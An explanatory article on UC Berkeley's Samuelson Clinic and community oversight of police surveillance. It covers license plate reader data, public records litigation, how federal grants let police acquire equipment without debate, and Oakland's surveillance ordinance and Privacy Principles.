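# The Samuelson Clinic and Community Oversight of Police Surveillance Technology

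## What is the Samuelson Clinic, and what do license plate readers record?

The Samuelson Law, Technology & Public Policy Clinic is a teaching clinic at the UC Berkeley School of Law. Its students do legal and policy work for clients under the supervision of experienced lawyers. The clinic works on issues from copyright to privacy, including how police acquire and use surveillance technology. One of the most widespread of these technologies is the license plate reader, a camera system that photographs passing vehicles, converts each plate to text, and stores it with the time and place. Police use the readers to find stolen cars and wanted people. Critics object that the databases hold the movements of millions of drivers who are not suspected of wrongdoing.

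Several California cities and counties have responded with a surveillance ordinance, a local law that requires public review and a vote by elected officials before an agency acquires or uses surveillance technology. The agency usually has to write an impact report on what the technology does, what it costs and how it may affect civil liberties. It also has to propose a use policy, a set of binding rules on how it may collect, use, keep and share the data. The day after Oakland's ordinance passed, Ozer of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) in California described it as sending every surveillance technology to both the city council and the Privacy Advisory Commission, a standing body of volunteer residents. The ACLU's model bill (2021) starts the process earlier, when an agency applies for a grant to buy the equipment.

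### A law office run by students

The clinic began with a student complaint. In January 1999, the law professor Lawrence Lessig filed a suit challenging a twenty-year extension of copyright terms and, on a tour of law schools, invited students to help by posting research to an open online forum. Some Berkeley students tried it but found that they had no client, supervisor or feedback on their work, all of which their classmates in the school's death penalty and human rights clinics had. Jason Schultz, one of the frustrated students, tells the story in *Pam Samuelson and the Emergence of the Technology Law and Policy Clinical* (2024).

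Other law schools' clinics were skeptical. They saw technology law as work for corporations and wondered whether students would end up helping startups raise money. The planners, whose champion was the Berkeley professor Pamela Samuelson, responded by excluding such clients. The clinic would represent librarians, journalists, activists, researchers, artists and privacy advocates, in matters whose outcome would affect more people than the client. Students would be the lead attorneys. The faculty voted to create the clinic in 2000. Schultz, now a law professor at New York University, calls the clinic the start of a movement. He was a participant and openly admires Samuelson, which may influence that judgment, but he also counts more than thirty similar clinics worldwide today.

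Deirdre Mulligan, previously staff counsel at the Center for Democracy and Technology in Washington, took over as director in January 2001, according to the Daily Journal's *Public Policy for Privacy Rights* (2001). Hall's *Looking Back (and Ahead!) at the Samuelson Clinic's 25th Anniversary* (2026) calls her the founding director and lists the anniversary celebration for September 24 and 25, 2026.

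A 2013 case illustrates how the clinic divides its work. After Edward Snowden's disclosures about the National Security Agency, the clinic represented three surveillance experts in filing an amicus brief, a submission from people who are not parties to a lawsuit, against the agency's bulk collection of phone records. The Berkeley Law Transcript's *Samuelson Clinic Students Take Aim at NSA* (2014) credits the research to three students, Jesse Koehler, Charlie Crain and Samia Hossain. Jennifer Urban, the director at the time, and Chris Hoofnagle supervised them. Two more students drafted a white paper proposing a new congressional inquiry modeled on the 1970s Church Committee.

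The clinic has also relied heavily on public records requests, which are legal demands for government documents. In 2009 it sent more than a dozen to federal agencies on behalf of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, to learn how investigators used social networking sites. Several agencies did not answer, and the clinic sued on EFF's behalf. EFF's page about the case lists Secret Service manuals on electronic surveillance among the released records.

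The clinic later used the same method to study California's counties. For *Electronic Monitoring of Youth in the California Juvenile Justice System*, Coen, Tung and colleagues (2017) asked all 58 counties for the rules that young people on ankle monitors must follow. They heard back from every county and published the documents. In a follow-up, Catherine Crump and her former student Amisha Gandhi examined where the location data went. Crump (2020) wrote in *Electronic monitoring of youth, and data sharing, widely used in California’s juvenile* that 35 of the 53 counties with monitoring programs shared data with police, mostly case by case, and three shared all of it. In Orange County, some police agencies could log in and check whether any monitored young person had been at the scene of a crime, a search much like the one a license plate database permits on anyone who drives.

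Crump, the clinic's director, worked on plate readers before she came to Berkeley. She graduated from Stanford Law School in 2004, clerked for a federal appeals judge and then spent nearly nine years as a staff attorney at the ACLU, where her cases included a challenge to the National Security Agency's phone records program. She was the clinic's associate director when Stanford Law School published *2014 Miles L. Rubin Award Recipient*. According to Stanford CIS's *Catherine Crump*, she also served as a senior policy advisor to the White House Domestic Policy Council, starting in 2023. She did her best-known work on plate readers for the ACLU, and her 2016 article on how police departments buy surveillance equipment is personal scholarship.

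### From photograph to database

A license plate reader uses a high-speed camera mounted on a patrol car, a bridge or a pole. The camera photographs every plate in view, on both parked and oncoming cars, at up to 60 plates a second according to The World's *How police license plate readers can invade your privacy* (2016). Software finds the plate in each image and turns its characters into text. The system then compares that text with a hot list, a list of plates police want to find. Hot lists typically draw on national records of stolen vehicles, felony warrants and child abduction alerts, and some include people on supervised release or on sex offender registers.

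A match, called a hit, triggers an alert within moments. In the Los Angeles systems at issue in the California Supreme Court's *American Civil Liberties Union Foundation of Southern California v. Superior Court* (2017), the alert goes to the officers in the police car or, if the camera is fixed, to a central dispatch unit. Whether or not there is a hit, the system stores a record, called a read, of the plate number, date, time and location, usually with the photograph. Months or years later, an officer with a new case can enter a plate number and retrieve every place where a camera recorded that car.

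*Time to break up with license plate readers* (Hidalgo, 2026) reports that the software now catalogs not only plates but also details such as a vehicle's make, model, color and even bumper stickers, and that the images often show drivers and passengers. Hidalgo, an attorney at the ACLU of Northern California, argues for removing the cameras altogether.

Hardly anyone objects to checking plates against a hot list. In Stanford CIS's *Police May Know Exactly Where You Were Last Tuesday*, Crump said the ACLU at first saw little privacy problem in a system that flagged stolen cars and fugitives, but changed its mind when it learned that police kept the scans whether or not there was a hit. Since then, the dispute has mainly been about the scans that didn't produce a hit.

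Police have a serious argument for keeping license plate reader data. When a crime comes to light on Friday, the car involved may have passed a camera on Tuesday, before anyone had a reason to look for it. The Los Angeles Times' *California Supreme Court decision could end secrecy over police capture of license* (2017) reports that law enforcement officials called the data invaluable for tracking down stolen cars, catching fugitives and solving other crimes. But this reasoning applies equally to every read of every car, and it supports keeping the data for a decade as much as for a month. Somebody therefore has to choose a retention period, the length of time an agency holds data before deleting it. In the early years of the technology, police departments mostly chose their own.

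### What the requests brought out

The first broad evidence came from the ACLU's *You Are Being Tracked* (2013), whose acknowledgments name Crump as the primary author. In July 2012, ACLU affiliates in 38 states and Washington, D.C. asked 587 police departments and state agencies for records on their use of plate readers. By publication, 293 had replied, providing more than 26,000 pages. Because about half of the agencies had not answered, the findings are better evidence of the range of practices than of what a typical department did.

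Maryland's network logged more than 29 million reads from January to May 2012, and about one in 500 was a hit. Of those hits, 97 percent concerned a suspended or revoked registration or the state's emissions inspection program. For every million plates read, 47 pointed to something more serious, such as a stolen car or a wanted person. In Minnesota, the State Patrol's 1,691,031 scans over three years led to 852 citations and 131 arrests, or roughly one citation or arrest for every 1,700 scans.

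Later releases gave similar proportions. Records published by the Center for Human Rights and Privacy (2015) show that the California Highway Patrol had 86,899 alerts from 27.5 million reads, or 0.3 percent. Piedmont, a small city surrounded by Oakland, sent a regional intelligence center about 8.8 million reads between December 2013 and June 2014, and 2,761 of them were hits, a rate ten times lower. These rates should be compared with care because they depend on what each agency puts on its hot list. Maryland's rate would have been much lower without the emissions cases. Hit rates also don't measure the benefit that police claim for stored data, which comes from later searches. They do show that nearly everything in the databases concerns people who were under no suspicion when the camera recorded them.

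Agencies kept the reads for widely different periods. Ohio's highway patrol deleted non-hits immediately. Minnesota's kept its data for 48 hours and so held fewer than 20,000 reads at any time. Milpitas, California, a city of 67,000 people with no retention policy, had 4.7 million reads, about 70 for each resident. Shared data could also outlast a short local limit. Greenbelt, Maryland, deleted its own copy after 30 days, but the state center that received the same reads kept them for a year. The ACLU recommended keeping unflagged data for days or weeks.

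Cyrus Farivar, a journalist at the technology site Ars Technica, then asked Oakland for every read its police had collected, and the city gave him the whole database. *Publication Gets Access to City's License Plate Database* (Hill, 2015) reports that 33 readers made more than 4.6 million reads of 1.1 million different plates from December 23, 2010 to May 31, 2014, or about 3,700 reads a day and four per plate. According to the car site TopSpeed, Ars Technica found a hit rate of 0.2 percent for four of the units over 16 months. The Verge Today's *Ars Technica has obtained Oakland's entire license plate reader database* gives a secondhand figure of 0.16 percent for the entire database. If that figure is right, about 7,400 reads had a link to suspected crime and nearly 4.6 million had none.

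The average of four reads per plate over three and a half years hides a very uneven spread, because a car that passes through town once counts as much as one that parks every night on a patrolled street. Farivar looked at a map of the reads for city council member Dan Kalb's plate and guessed the block in North Oakland where Kalb lived. The cameras had recorded the car there about 30 times. Crump, by then at Berkeley and speaking as an outside expert, told Ars Technica what else such clusters could reveal, in remarks preserved in Stanford CIS's *We know where you've been*. A car outside the Lighthouse Mosque at times of worship probably belongs to a Muslim. One that is often outside a bar called Beer Revolution may belong to a craft beer enthusiast, "although possibly with a drinking problem." Crump worded both as guesses, and a database can just as easily expose people to wrong ones.

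The World reports that Oakland's police used to keep each license plate read for years, but after Farivar's article they limited that to six months, except for plates under investigation.

EFF made a separate request to Oakland and received eight days of data. Police had recorded 63,272 reads, possibly using as few as two cars, and 39,274 of the 48,717 different plates appeared only once. When EFF compared the reads with census and crime maps, they were disproportionately in lower-income neighborhoods and matched reported crime poorly, even car crime. EFF had chosen a week of Ramadan to test whether police were watching mosques, and found little sign of it. Eight days is a small sample, and patrol cars inevitably record many plates near their own headquarters, so the neighborhood pattern is suggestive at most. The data also contained 150 obvious errors, including road signs, such as "CAUTION",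 that the software had read as plates. A hit rate of 0.2 percent would produce about as many hits as there were obvious errors, and the error count excludes any misreading that produced a plausible plate.

There is no documented case of the Samuelson Clinic requesting or suing for license plate data. Its known work seeking records concerns social networks and ankle monitors.

### The Los Angeles ruling and SB 34

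Oakland released its license plate reads, but agencies in Los Angeles refused to release theirs. In August and September 2012, the ACLU Foundation of Southern California and EFF each asked the city's police department and the county sheriff for a week of reads. The groups wanted to see, among other things, whether police were scanning some neighborhoods more than others. The police department was recording about 1.2 million cars a week and keeping the data for five years, which implies about 300 million stored reads. Both agencies withheld the data as "records of investigations," which the California Public Records Act exempts from disclosure. The groups sued in May 2013 and lost in two courts.

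In August 2017, the California Supreme Court disagreed with the lower courts about that exemption. It reasoned that an investigation is a targeted inquiry into a particular crime, whereas police scan plates expecting the vast majority to be irrelevant. The exemption is meant to protect confidential choices, such as an informant's decision to come forward, and bulk collection reveals few of those. The court also noted that, under the agencies' argument, police could put a single plate on the hot list, scan every car in Los Angeles and call all the scans an investigation of that one plate. Searching the database later does not turn the stored scans into investigative records either.

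The groups still did not get the raw data. A second provision of the act lets an agency withhold a record if the public interest in withholding it clearly outweighs the interest in disclosure, and the California Supreme Court sided with the police on this provision. Raw reads would help the public judge how far the cameras threaten privacy, but releasing them would expose everyone whose plate the cameras had caught. Oakland's data had already shown this risk. One resident whose car Farivar found in the data told Ars Technica, as quoted by the security company Sophos, that it was "kind of scary" that anyone could get the information. The department's spokesman, a police captain, took the opposite view and told reporters, "We have nothing to hide."

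The court sent the remaining question, whether the data could be disguised, back to the trial judge. One method replaces each plate with its own invented number. This preserves patterns of movement, so if number 1111111 appears outside an office by day and an apartment building by night, someone may work out whose car it is and see everywhere else it was scanned. The alternative is to publish two separate lists, one of how often each plate was scanned and one of the times and places of all scans. This protects drivers better and could still be used to answer the question about neighborhoods, but it would no longer show how much the police can learn about any one person.

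By then, California had a law on plate readers, SB 34, which took effect on January 1, 2016. As the court summarized it, a public agency may not sell, share or transfer the data except to another public agency, and then only as the law otherwise permits. Hidalgo says this bars sharing with federal agencies and with police outside California, though civil rights groups accuse many departments of having been slow to comply. The law lets individuals harmed by a violation sue. According to Hidalgo, it does little to limit how many plate reads an agency collects or how long it keeps them.

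## How do police acquire surveillance technology without public debate?

A city council controls its police department largely through the budget. When the police want new equipment, they have to ask for the money, and council members can ask what it is for. In *Surveillance Policy Making by Procurement*, Crump (2016) argues that when federal grants provide the money instead, police can acquire powerful surveillance tools before elected officials or the public understand them, and before anyone has written rules for their use.

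After the attacks of September 11, 2001, Congress greatly expanded grant funding for local police and emergency services. Between fiscal years 2003 and 2014, the two largest programs of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) were the State Homeland Security Program, which awarded $9.9 billion to states, and the Urban Areas Security Initiative, which awarded $8.4 billion to cities at high risk of terrorism. A Justice Department program added nearly $3.8 billion over the same years. These totals include training and many kinds of equipment, and few programs recorded how much went to surveillance. However, the Justice Department reported that in its 2012 program year, 113 state and local governments used its grants to buy license plate readers and 371 used them to buy video observation equipment.

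None of the statutes or regulations governing the grants that Crump studied required local elected officials to take part in the decision, and the federal government didn't require a use policy either. Crump accepts that cities may reasonably want different amounts of surveillance, depending on their crime rates and how much they trust their police, but she argues that every system needs a use policy.

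Equipment bought to fight terrorism ends up in routine policing because terrorism is much rarer than other crime. In 2013, the city council of Tacoma, Washington, accepted about $190,000 in port security money for a device that was supposed to help with improvised explosives. A newspaper later revealed that it was a stingray, which locates cell phones. According to records that Crump cites, police had used it 168 times, in cases ranging from murder to the theft of a city laptop, but never to find a bomb. Similarly, nearly all hits in Maryland's license plate data concerned registrations or emissions, and only 59 reads in early 2012 were of cars linked to people on a watch list for gangs and terrorist organizations.

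This arrangement makes it hard to say who is responsible. Congress funded the equipment without requiring rules for its use, local officials approved the money without asking for rules, and the police didn't write any. The Supreme Court forbids Congress to order local officials to carry out federal programs, partly because voters would not know whom to blame. The Court lets Congress attach conditions to grants on the theory that local officials can refuse the money and so remain accountable. Crump argues that her case studies cast doubt on that distinction, because voters blamed their city councils and hardly anyone blamed Congress.

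### Seattle's drone

In 2008, Seattle's city council authorized the police chief to accept about $3.6 million in federal money to train first responders for terrorist attacks. The ordinance did not mention a drone, but in 2010 the police spent about $82,500 of the grant on one. Council members learned of it from the news in 2012, after EFF sued the Federal Aviation Administration for records and the agency released a list of authorized drone users. "We didn't even know we owned drones," said council member Nick Licata, who recalled someone replying that the council had approved them two years earlier.

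The drone weighed just over two pounds, flew for about ten minutes and was too loud to spy on anyone. Crump doubts it was much of a threat to civil liberties or much help to the police. But by the time the police held an open house to explain it, residents were so angry that they shouted insults. The mayor ended the program in February 2013.

A second federal grant, of nearly $5 million, paid for a wireless network to connect thirty cameras. Police told the council in May 2012 that the cameras would watch port facilities and the shoreline, and the council approved the grant unanimously. The police also put cameras in heavily populated parts of downtown that had no port facilities. Reporters later discovered that the network could track anyone carrying a Wi-Fi device, and the city shelved it. Ed Murray, who became mayor in 2014, said that when federal money was available, "we go after the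 money," perhaps without considering whether the city wanted the equipment.

The council responded in 2013 with what Crump describes as the first local ordinance of its kind in the country. City departments had to get the council's approval before acquiring surveillance equipment. They also had to submit written rules on where and how they would use it, reduce privacy risks, and handle the data.

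The ordinance had a broad exemption for police, who did not need approval for equipment they used temporarily in a criminal investigation based on reasonable suspicion. By Crump's reading, police who suspected prostitution at a business could apparently set up a license plate reader in its parking lot and record every car without asking the council. More than two years after the ordinance passed, police had not brought any acquisitions to the council. The law may have discouraged them from buying equipment, or they may have been relying on the exemption. Doug Klunder of the ACLU of Washington thought the law had worked, noting that police had consulted privacy advocates and the council about facial recognition even though the ordinance covered only equipment, not software.

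### San Diego's facial recognition

The agency that acquired the technology in San Diego, the Automated Regional Justice Information System (ARJIS), did not answer to any one city council. ARJIS shares data among 82 local, state and federal agencies. It belongs to a regional planning body that deals mostly with transportation and housing, and almost no members of the public attend that body's meetings. Law enforcement held nine of the fifteen votes on the committee overseeing ARJIS, and elected officials held the other six. The committee was mainly advisory, and a subcommittee made up almost entirely of law enforcement officers held the real power.

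In 2007, the Justice Department gave the agency $418,000 for policing research, and the agency apparently first deployed a facial recognition system in 2011. An officer photographed someone with a tablet, and within about fifteen seconds the system displayed up to ten possible matches from local booking photos. EFF and the Center for Investigative Reporting revealed the program to the public in November 2013, when officers were already using 178 tablets. Members of the planning body's board said they had been only dimly aware of it. One of them, county supervisor Ron Roberts, said it would have taken years of research to find out what the agency was doing.

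The board then required the agency to get its approval before applying for federal grants. A review had recommended giving elected officials a 6–5 majority on the oversight committee, but police chiefs objected and the board settled on a 6–6 split. In February 2015, the board adopted a use policy. Officers could scan people who were unable to identify themselves, and people detained on reasonable suspicion who had no ID or seemed to be using a false one. They had to delete the photos within 24 hours.

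Crump writes that the system's design, rather than a written use policy, limited its use at first. But while the system was still a pilot, ARJIS (2013) described a draft policy on retention, sharing, audit logs and training, along with a privacy impact assessment. The agency's elected board adopted no rules until after the publicity.

### Oakland's Domain Awareness Center

Oakland's staff were much more open with their council. In June 2009, three days before a federal deadline, they sent it a memo about a joint grant application with the Port of Oakland. They proposed a Domain Awareness Center, a hub that would combine existing surveillance feeds from the port, roads and utilities "and ultimately establish a citywide system." The center would not collect any new data, but it would let an officer who saw something suspicious on a camera check in the same program which cars had recently passed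 a nearby license plate reader. Crump found that the idea seemed to come from the priorities of federal grant administrators, who favored regional projects, rather than from the city.

In July 2010, staff asked the council's public safety committee to accept $2.9 million for the center. No council member asked a question, no resident spoke, and the committee approved the request unanimously in less than two minutes. The full council then passed it, with no press coverage, as one of 65 items on its consent calendar, a list of uncontroversial business that it approves with a single vote.

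Three years later, the staff asked for up to $2 million more. They wanted to add feeds from school and state highway cameras, and raised the possibility of including private ones. Council member Dan Kalb asked whether the cameras were all on port property. The city's emergency manager replied that the center would also include any existing city cameras. The committee again approved the money unanimously.

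This time residents paid attention. Newspapers had begun publishing Edward Snowden's disclosures only weeks earlier, which may explain some of the change. Residents also had local reasons for distrust. The Black Panthers began in Oakland with armed patrols to monitor the police, and the FBI later targeted them for surveillance. In 2000, a new officer exposed colleagues who were beating and framing people in West Oakland, and the city eventually settled with 119 people for $10.9 million. About a dozen people spoke against the center at the next council meeting, and fifty came to the one after that. The council accepted the money but limited the center to feeds owned by the city and the port, and told staff to write a privacy policy.

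The Oakland Privacy Working Group then discovered that staff had hired a contractor in violation of a city ban on doing business with companies involved in nuclear weapons. Each time staff returned to the council to replace the contractor, opponents had another chance to object. Staff had also failed to write the privacy policy by January 2014. When they hurriedly produced an outline, one council member called it "a draft of a draft of a draft." By then, the center included 137 port cameras and 40 city traffic cameras, although the emergency manager had told the council the previous summer that the city had only four or five.

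In March 2014, 149 people signed up to speak at the council meeting, and nearly all of those who spoke opposed the center. Perhaps a third said they were Muslim and spoke about surveillance since 2001. Others recalled the FBI's campaign against the Panthers or how police had treated Occupy Oakland protesters. A closely divided council restricted the center to the port and removed the traffic cameras and gunshot sensors elsewhere in the city. It also required its approval for any new capabilities or data sharing, and set up a committee of residents to write the privacy policy.

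The committee met with city staff 18 times in its first six months, always in public. Its policy listed the events for which staff could use the center, such as a bomb threat, an active shooter or an earthquake. Staff could store data only if it was relevant to one of those events, and could share it only under a court order or an agreement approved by the council. The council adopted the policy unanimously in June 2015, and some of the center's critics said they were satisfied. The council also made the committee's role permanent by creating the Privacy Advisory Commission, which helped develop the ordinance Oakland passed in 2018.

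### Remedies and their limits

Crump begins with the federal government because only it could fix the problem nationwide. Congress could require local elected officials to approve a grant application before police submit it, when the officials can still suggest a different technology or drop the idea. It could also require an impact report, an idea Crump credits to Deirdre Mulligan, the Samuelson Clinic's first director. In 2006, Mulligan urged DHS to require privacy assessments from cities seeking grants for video surveillance. Congress could also require elected officials to approve a use policy before police turn the equipment on. The federal government already requires privacy policies from the regional intelligence centers it funds.

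States could impose the same requirements. One influential state might be enough to start a trend, as California did with its law requiring businesses to tell customers about data breaches, which 46 states copied. Cities and counties could pass surveillance ordinances on their own. Larger cities could also hire a privacy officer, though few could afford one. In 2016, the police department in Washington, D.C. appeared to be the only one in the country with a full-time privacy officer.

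Crump doubts some of these remedies because of Oakland's experience. City staff there had voluntarily done much of what Seattle's ordinance required. They told the council about the project before applying for the grant and presented it again in a public meeting, but the council missed its significance. An impact report can inform officials only if they have the time and interest to understand it. Oakland's committee solved that problem, but it relied on residents willing to spend their evenings and weekends in meetings, and Crump thinks few other cities have enough of them.

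### Does the argument hold up?

Crump's three cases cannot show how common the problem is, both because there are so few and because of how she chose them. She selected cases where journalists or advocates had already exposed an acquisition made without consulting the public or elected representatives, and where good records were available. This excluded cities where a council read the grant application carefully and refused it. She acknowledges that the cases cannot establish cause and effect, and uses them to identify conditions that other cities might share. Some broader supporting evidence comes from a 2014 White House review of federal support for police equipment, which found that local elected officials were often not involved in deciding what to acquire.

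The cases also suggest that holding a vote matters less than what officials know when they vote. The Seattle and Oakland councils both voted to accept the money, so a federal rule requiring a vote at that stage would have changed little by itself. An accurate description of the equipment would probably have helped in Seattle, where police had left out the drone and the downtown cameras. The Oakland council needed someone to explain why the description mattered.

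Police can also avoid a city council without federal money. Seattle's council had barred the use of certain funds for cameras in parks, so in 2008 police installed them with money from another source. Police can also work with private companies. *Indiscriminate Data Surveillance* (Friedman and Citron, 2024) describes police and companies gathering personal data together "largely in a regulatory vacuum." In 2024, the state of California arranged for cameras to be installed in Oakland. A local ordinance that applies regardless of who pays therefore covers more than a condition on federal grants would.

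San Diego's system avoided public debate and still became popular with officers, which might seem to count against Crump's argument. She describes the system as a success and suggests that it fit local needs because the grant was meant for policing from the start. But later reporting shows that little was known about its results. Voice of San Diego (2022) reports that officers made more than 65,000 scans between 2016 and 2018, but none of the police agencies it surveyed tracked whether scans led to arrests or prosecutions. beSpacific quotes an article in which a spokesperson was unaware of any that had. This doesn't prove that no scans did, but it means the program's success consisted mainly of officers using it.

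The use policy was also weak because, according to EFF, each agency investigated misuse by its own members, including Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) and the Border Patrol. California's governor then signed a three-year moratorium on police use of the technology, as EFF informed the agency in *Suspension of TACIDS Face Recognition Program* (2019). Biometric Update's *Police and ICE facial biometrics system in San Diego shut down* reports that the law ended the program. The city of San Diego later passed its own surveillance ordinance, but in June 2022 its council voted 5–4 to exempt officers on federal task forces from disclosing the technology they use, Voice of San Diego reports.

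Federal grants have changed since 2016, though mostly not in the way Crump proposed. DHS's *Fiscal Year 2026 Homeland Security Grant Program* (2026) offers $1.064 billion, including $394 million for the state program and $584 million for urban areas. Both amounts are below the programs' yearly averages from 2003 to 2014, and the state program's is less than half its average. Task forces and regional intelligence centers may still spend the money on surveillance technology. They may also use it to write procedures for sharing information, but the notice does not make this a condition of buying the technology.

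The new conditions mostly serve other federal priorities, several of them set by executive orders in 2025. States and urban areas must spend at least 10 percent of their awards on border and immigration enforcement, for example by having local officers trained to work with ICE. For the urban area that includes San Francisco, San Jose and Oakland, the minimum is about $2.9 million of a $28.7 million allocation. DHS will also withhold 20 percent of each award until the recipient proves it has met election rules, such as checking the citizenship of registered voters. Police who use a grant for counterterrorism equipment may therefore also commit their region to immigration enforcement, which gives local officials another reason to review the application before it is submitted.

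The rules for drone detection equipment come closer to Crump's proposals. Before buying it, recipients must write operating procedures that respect the First and Fourth Amendments, which protect free speech and prohibit unreasonable searches. They must also consult legal experts and a federal grants officer, but the purchase instructions do not mention a city council.

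## What has the clinic contributed to local oversight laws?

The clinic's best-documented contribution in Oakland is a set of seven Privacy Principles, which its students drafted in 2019 and the city council adopted in 2020. The principles cover personal information throughout city government, including library cards and rent records. Others developed the city's earlier surveillance ordinance, which governs police equipment. The City of Oakland's *PAC Surveillance Technology Ordinance* (2018) credits the Privacy Advisory Commission with developing it over 18 months. EFF traces the wider movement to a model ordinance that ACLU affiliates in California developed in 2014.

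### The commission and the ordinance

Oakland created its Privacy Advisory Commission in January 2016. The Oakland City Council's *Ordinance Establishing the Privacy Advisory Commission* (2015) provides for nine unpaid members, at least six of them Oakland residents. The mayor appoints the members and the council confirms them. The council wanted a mix of backgrounds, including a privacy lawyer or activist, an auditor, a computer security professional and someone from law enforcement who had worked with surveillance equipment. Nobody with a financial interest in a company that sells such equipment may serve. The commission can draft laws, hold public meetings and make recommendations, but it cannot block a purchase.

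San Francisco gives a similar job to a committee of thirteen department heads and two members of the public, according to EFF. Oakland's volunteers are more independent of the agencies they review. They are also more likely to agree with one another, since all must have shown an interest in privacy rights. Media Alliance's *What Cities Can Learn from the Nation’s Only Privacy Commission* (2020) reports that in four years the members had cast one "no" vote and abstained three times. The chair, local privacy advocate Brian Hofer, said he would resign if he had to send the council a 5–4 vote.

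The council passed the surveillance ordinance unanimously in May 2018. The Oakland City Council's *Ordinance Amending Oakland Municipal Code Chapter 9.64* (2021) sets out the procedure as amended in January 2021. If the police want a federal grant for a new kind of camera, for example, city staff must notify the commission's chair before applying, and the chair puts the matter on the next meeting's agenda. At the meeting, staff explain why they need the equipment, and the commission can object or suggest changes. Crump had wanted elected officials to approve such applications before police submit them, but Oakland requires the council's approval only before the city accepts the money.

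Staff then write an impact report and a use policy. In the impact report, they must explain which alternatives they considered and why each was inadequate, and describe any failures or abuses when other governments used the technology. The use policy must list the authorized uses, justify the retention period, and set penalties for violations and rules for sharing data. The commission has 90 days to recommend that the council adopt, change or reject the policy. If it misses that deadline, staff can go to the council without a recommendation.

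At a public meeting, the council must consider the commission's recommendation and then decide whether the benefits to the community outweigh the costs. It must also find that the plan protects residents' rights and liberties, and that no cheaper or less intrusive option would work as well.

Each year afterward, staff report how much data the technology gathered, who received it, what complaints and violations arose, and whether the technology achieved its purpose. The council uses that report to reconsider its decision. If the council no longer finds that the benefits outweigh the costs, the city must stop using the technology or the council must change the use policy to fix the problem.

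Anyone can sue to make the city obey the ordinance or a use policy. People whose information the city collected or used in violation of the rules can also recover damages of at least $1,000 or $100 per day of the violation, whichever is greater. A plaintiff who wins recovers legal fees. The ordinance also protects employees who report violations and voids nondisclosure agreements that conflict with it. A Lawfare article comparing 14 local laws recommended in particular that cities do more to prevent such agreements, because vendors use them to shield their products from scrutiny.

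Equipment that the city already owned in 2018 can stay in use until the council votes on it. Staff list that equipment, the commission ranks it by potential harm to civil liberties, and reviews start with the highest-ranked items. Police may also use unapproved technology in an emergency involving death or serious injury, or at an event that attracts at least 10,000 people and could draw national media attention. They must stop when the emergency or event ends and report the use to the commission.

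*Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* (Pandey and Saxena, 2026) reports that the ordinance's organizers immediately saw the emergency clause as a way for the city to evade the law. The provision for large events looks easier to abuse, because a big protest can qualify on the expectation that an emergency may occur.

The council has since banned some technologies outright. The Oakland Privacy Advisory Commission's *Meeting Agenda* (2019) for May includes a proposal by commissioners Hofer and Heather Patterson to prohibit facial recognition. The council added that ban to the ordinance. In January 2021 it extended the ban to other software that identifies people from a distance, for example by voice, and to predictive policing, which uses past data to forecast where crime will happen or who will be involved.

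### Nearly four years on license plate readers

The police first brought the commission a draft policy for their license plate readers in January 2019. They had 35 sets of cameras, all on patrol cars. In the impact report, part of the Oakland Privacy Advisory Commission's *Meeting Agenda* (2019) for April, they acknowledged that they had not tracked the readers' use in a way that made their effect easy to analyze. They reported at least two homicide suspects whose arrests depended heavily on the data, and 147 cases in which investigators had asked for a search. The number of requests does not measure how often the data helped investigators.

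At the April meeting, a resident named J.P. Masser asked whether the police meant to use the readers for all crimes, only for serious felonies, or on routine patrol. The commissioners wanted a specific list of allowable uses, like the one in the Domain Awareness Center's policy. One of them, Raymundo Jacquez III, was also concerned about the retention period, then six months.

Lieutenant Robert Rosen, who had worked on homicides for six years and used the data every day, replied that officers could not search it at random. They had to enter an incident number and explain each search. The commission put off its decision and asked for a clearer policy.

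Later statements by police cast doubt on Rosen's answer. According to the Oakland City Council's *Resolution Approving the Privacy Advisory Commission Recommended Oakland Police Department (OPD) Automated* (2022), police told the commission that their system was outdated and that they needed a newer one to provide data on how and why staff searched it. Officers may well have been typing in their reasons, but if the department could not produce those reasons, the commission could not check them.

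In February 2021, the commission voted unanimously to recommend that police stop using the readers for two years. In his motion, Hofer accused the department of refusing for years to follow its own policy and state law, and of refusing to honor public records requests. He also cited a lack of evidence that the readers worked. That May, the council could approve the policy or end the program, but it sent the matter back to the commission instead.

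Police returned in August with annual reports for 2019 and 2020. They said they could not produce earlier ones because they had already destroyed the data. They were willing to keep reads for less than a year, but their lawyers said state law did not support it. The difficulty came from general rules on city records, which preserve evidence of what a government did but can also prolong its surveillance of residents. According to the clinic's guidance on the Privacy Principles, California cities must keep most records for two years, though they may destroy routine video monitoring after one.

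By November 2021, Hofer accepted that some things had improved, including the retention period, but the commission again voted unanimously for a two-year halt. In October 2022, it recommended conditions in case the council approved the program anyway. One was an upgrade to the auditing software, estimated to cost $16,000.

Later that month, all eight council members voted to approve the readers. They found that the benefits outweighed the costs, although the commission had twice concluded that police had not demonstrated the benefits. By then, police had supplied more than 30 examples of the readers providing leads on violent crime. The council required police to delete reads after six months, except those they had identified as evidence, and to have at least reasonable suspicion before searching the database. It also barred police from sharing data to help prosecute people over reproductive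 health care. Every quarter, police had to report the reason for each search and whether the readers had helped resolve the case.

The commission failed to stop the program but considerably influenced its rules. Pandey and Saxena argue that public agencies tend to absorb suggestions that fit their procedures and filter out demands not to use a technology at all. This review fits their description closely, although they regard Oakland as a partial exception. The delay did little to hinder the police, because the ordinance let them keep using the readers until the council voted.

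### Seven principles for the rest of the city

The clinic's students worked with the commission during the same months. Courtney Reed and Amisha Gandhi presented draft principles in March 2019, after interviewing officials in Seattle and Portland, Oregon, about their processes. They had also met with Oakland's race and equity director, its chief privacy officer and staff from the city clerk's office. According to CityLab (2019), the clinic developed the final draft, which the commission considered in May along with a guidance document with many invented examples.

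The equity principle commits the city to collecting information without discriminating against any community. When possible, the city should offer people an alternative to handing over their information. The principle on collection and retention allows the city to gather information only for a specific purpose and keep it only as long as that purpose justifies. The guidance warns against "sleeping data," which a city stores and later uses for a purpose nobody foresaw. Reads that produce no hit are similar, except that police keep them because they expect to search some of them later.

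Once the city has the information, the management principle calls for security updates, encryption and deletion, and for departments to combine their records only when they must. Under the third-party principle, the city shares information only when necessary to provide a service. In one example, a fictional vendor, LicenseCam, asks the police for monthly success rates and the raw plate data behind them. After the commission reviews the contract, the city agrees to provide the rates but not the data.

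The public records principle addresses the conflict between openness and privacy that Oakland faced when it gave Farivar its plate database. The city promises to protect individuals while preserving the openness that the California Public Records Act requires. Under the transparency principle, it promises to explain what it collects and why, in plain language and at a useful time. Under the accountability principle, it promises to review surveillance technology in public and invites residents to comment on whether it is following the other six principles.

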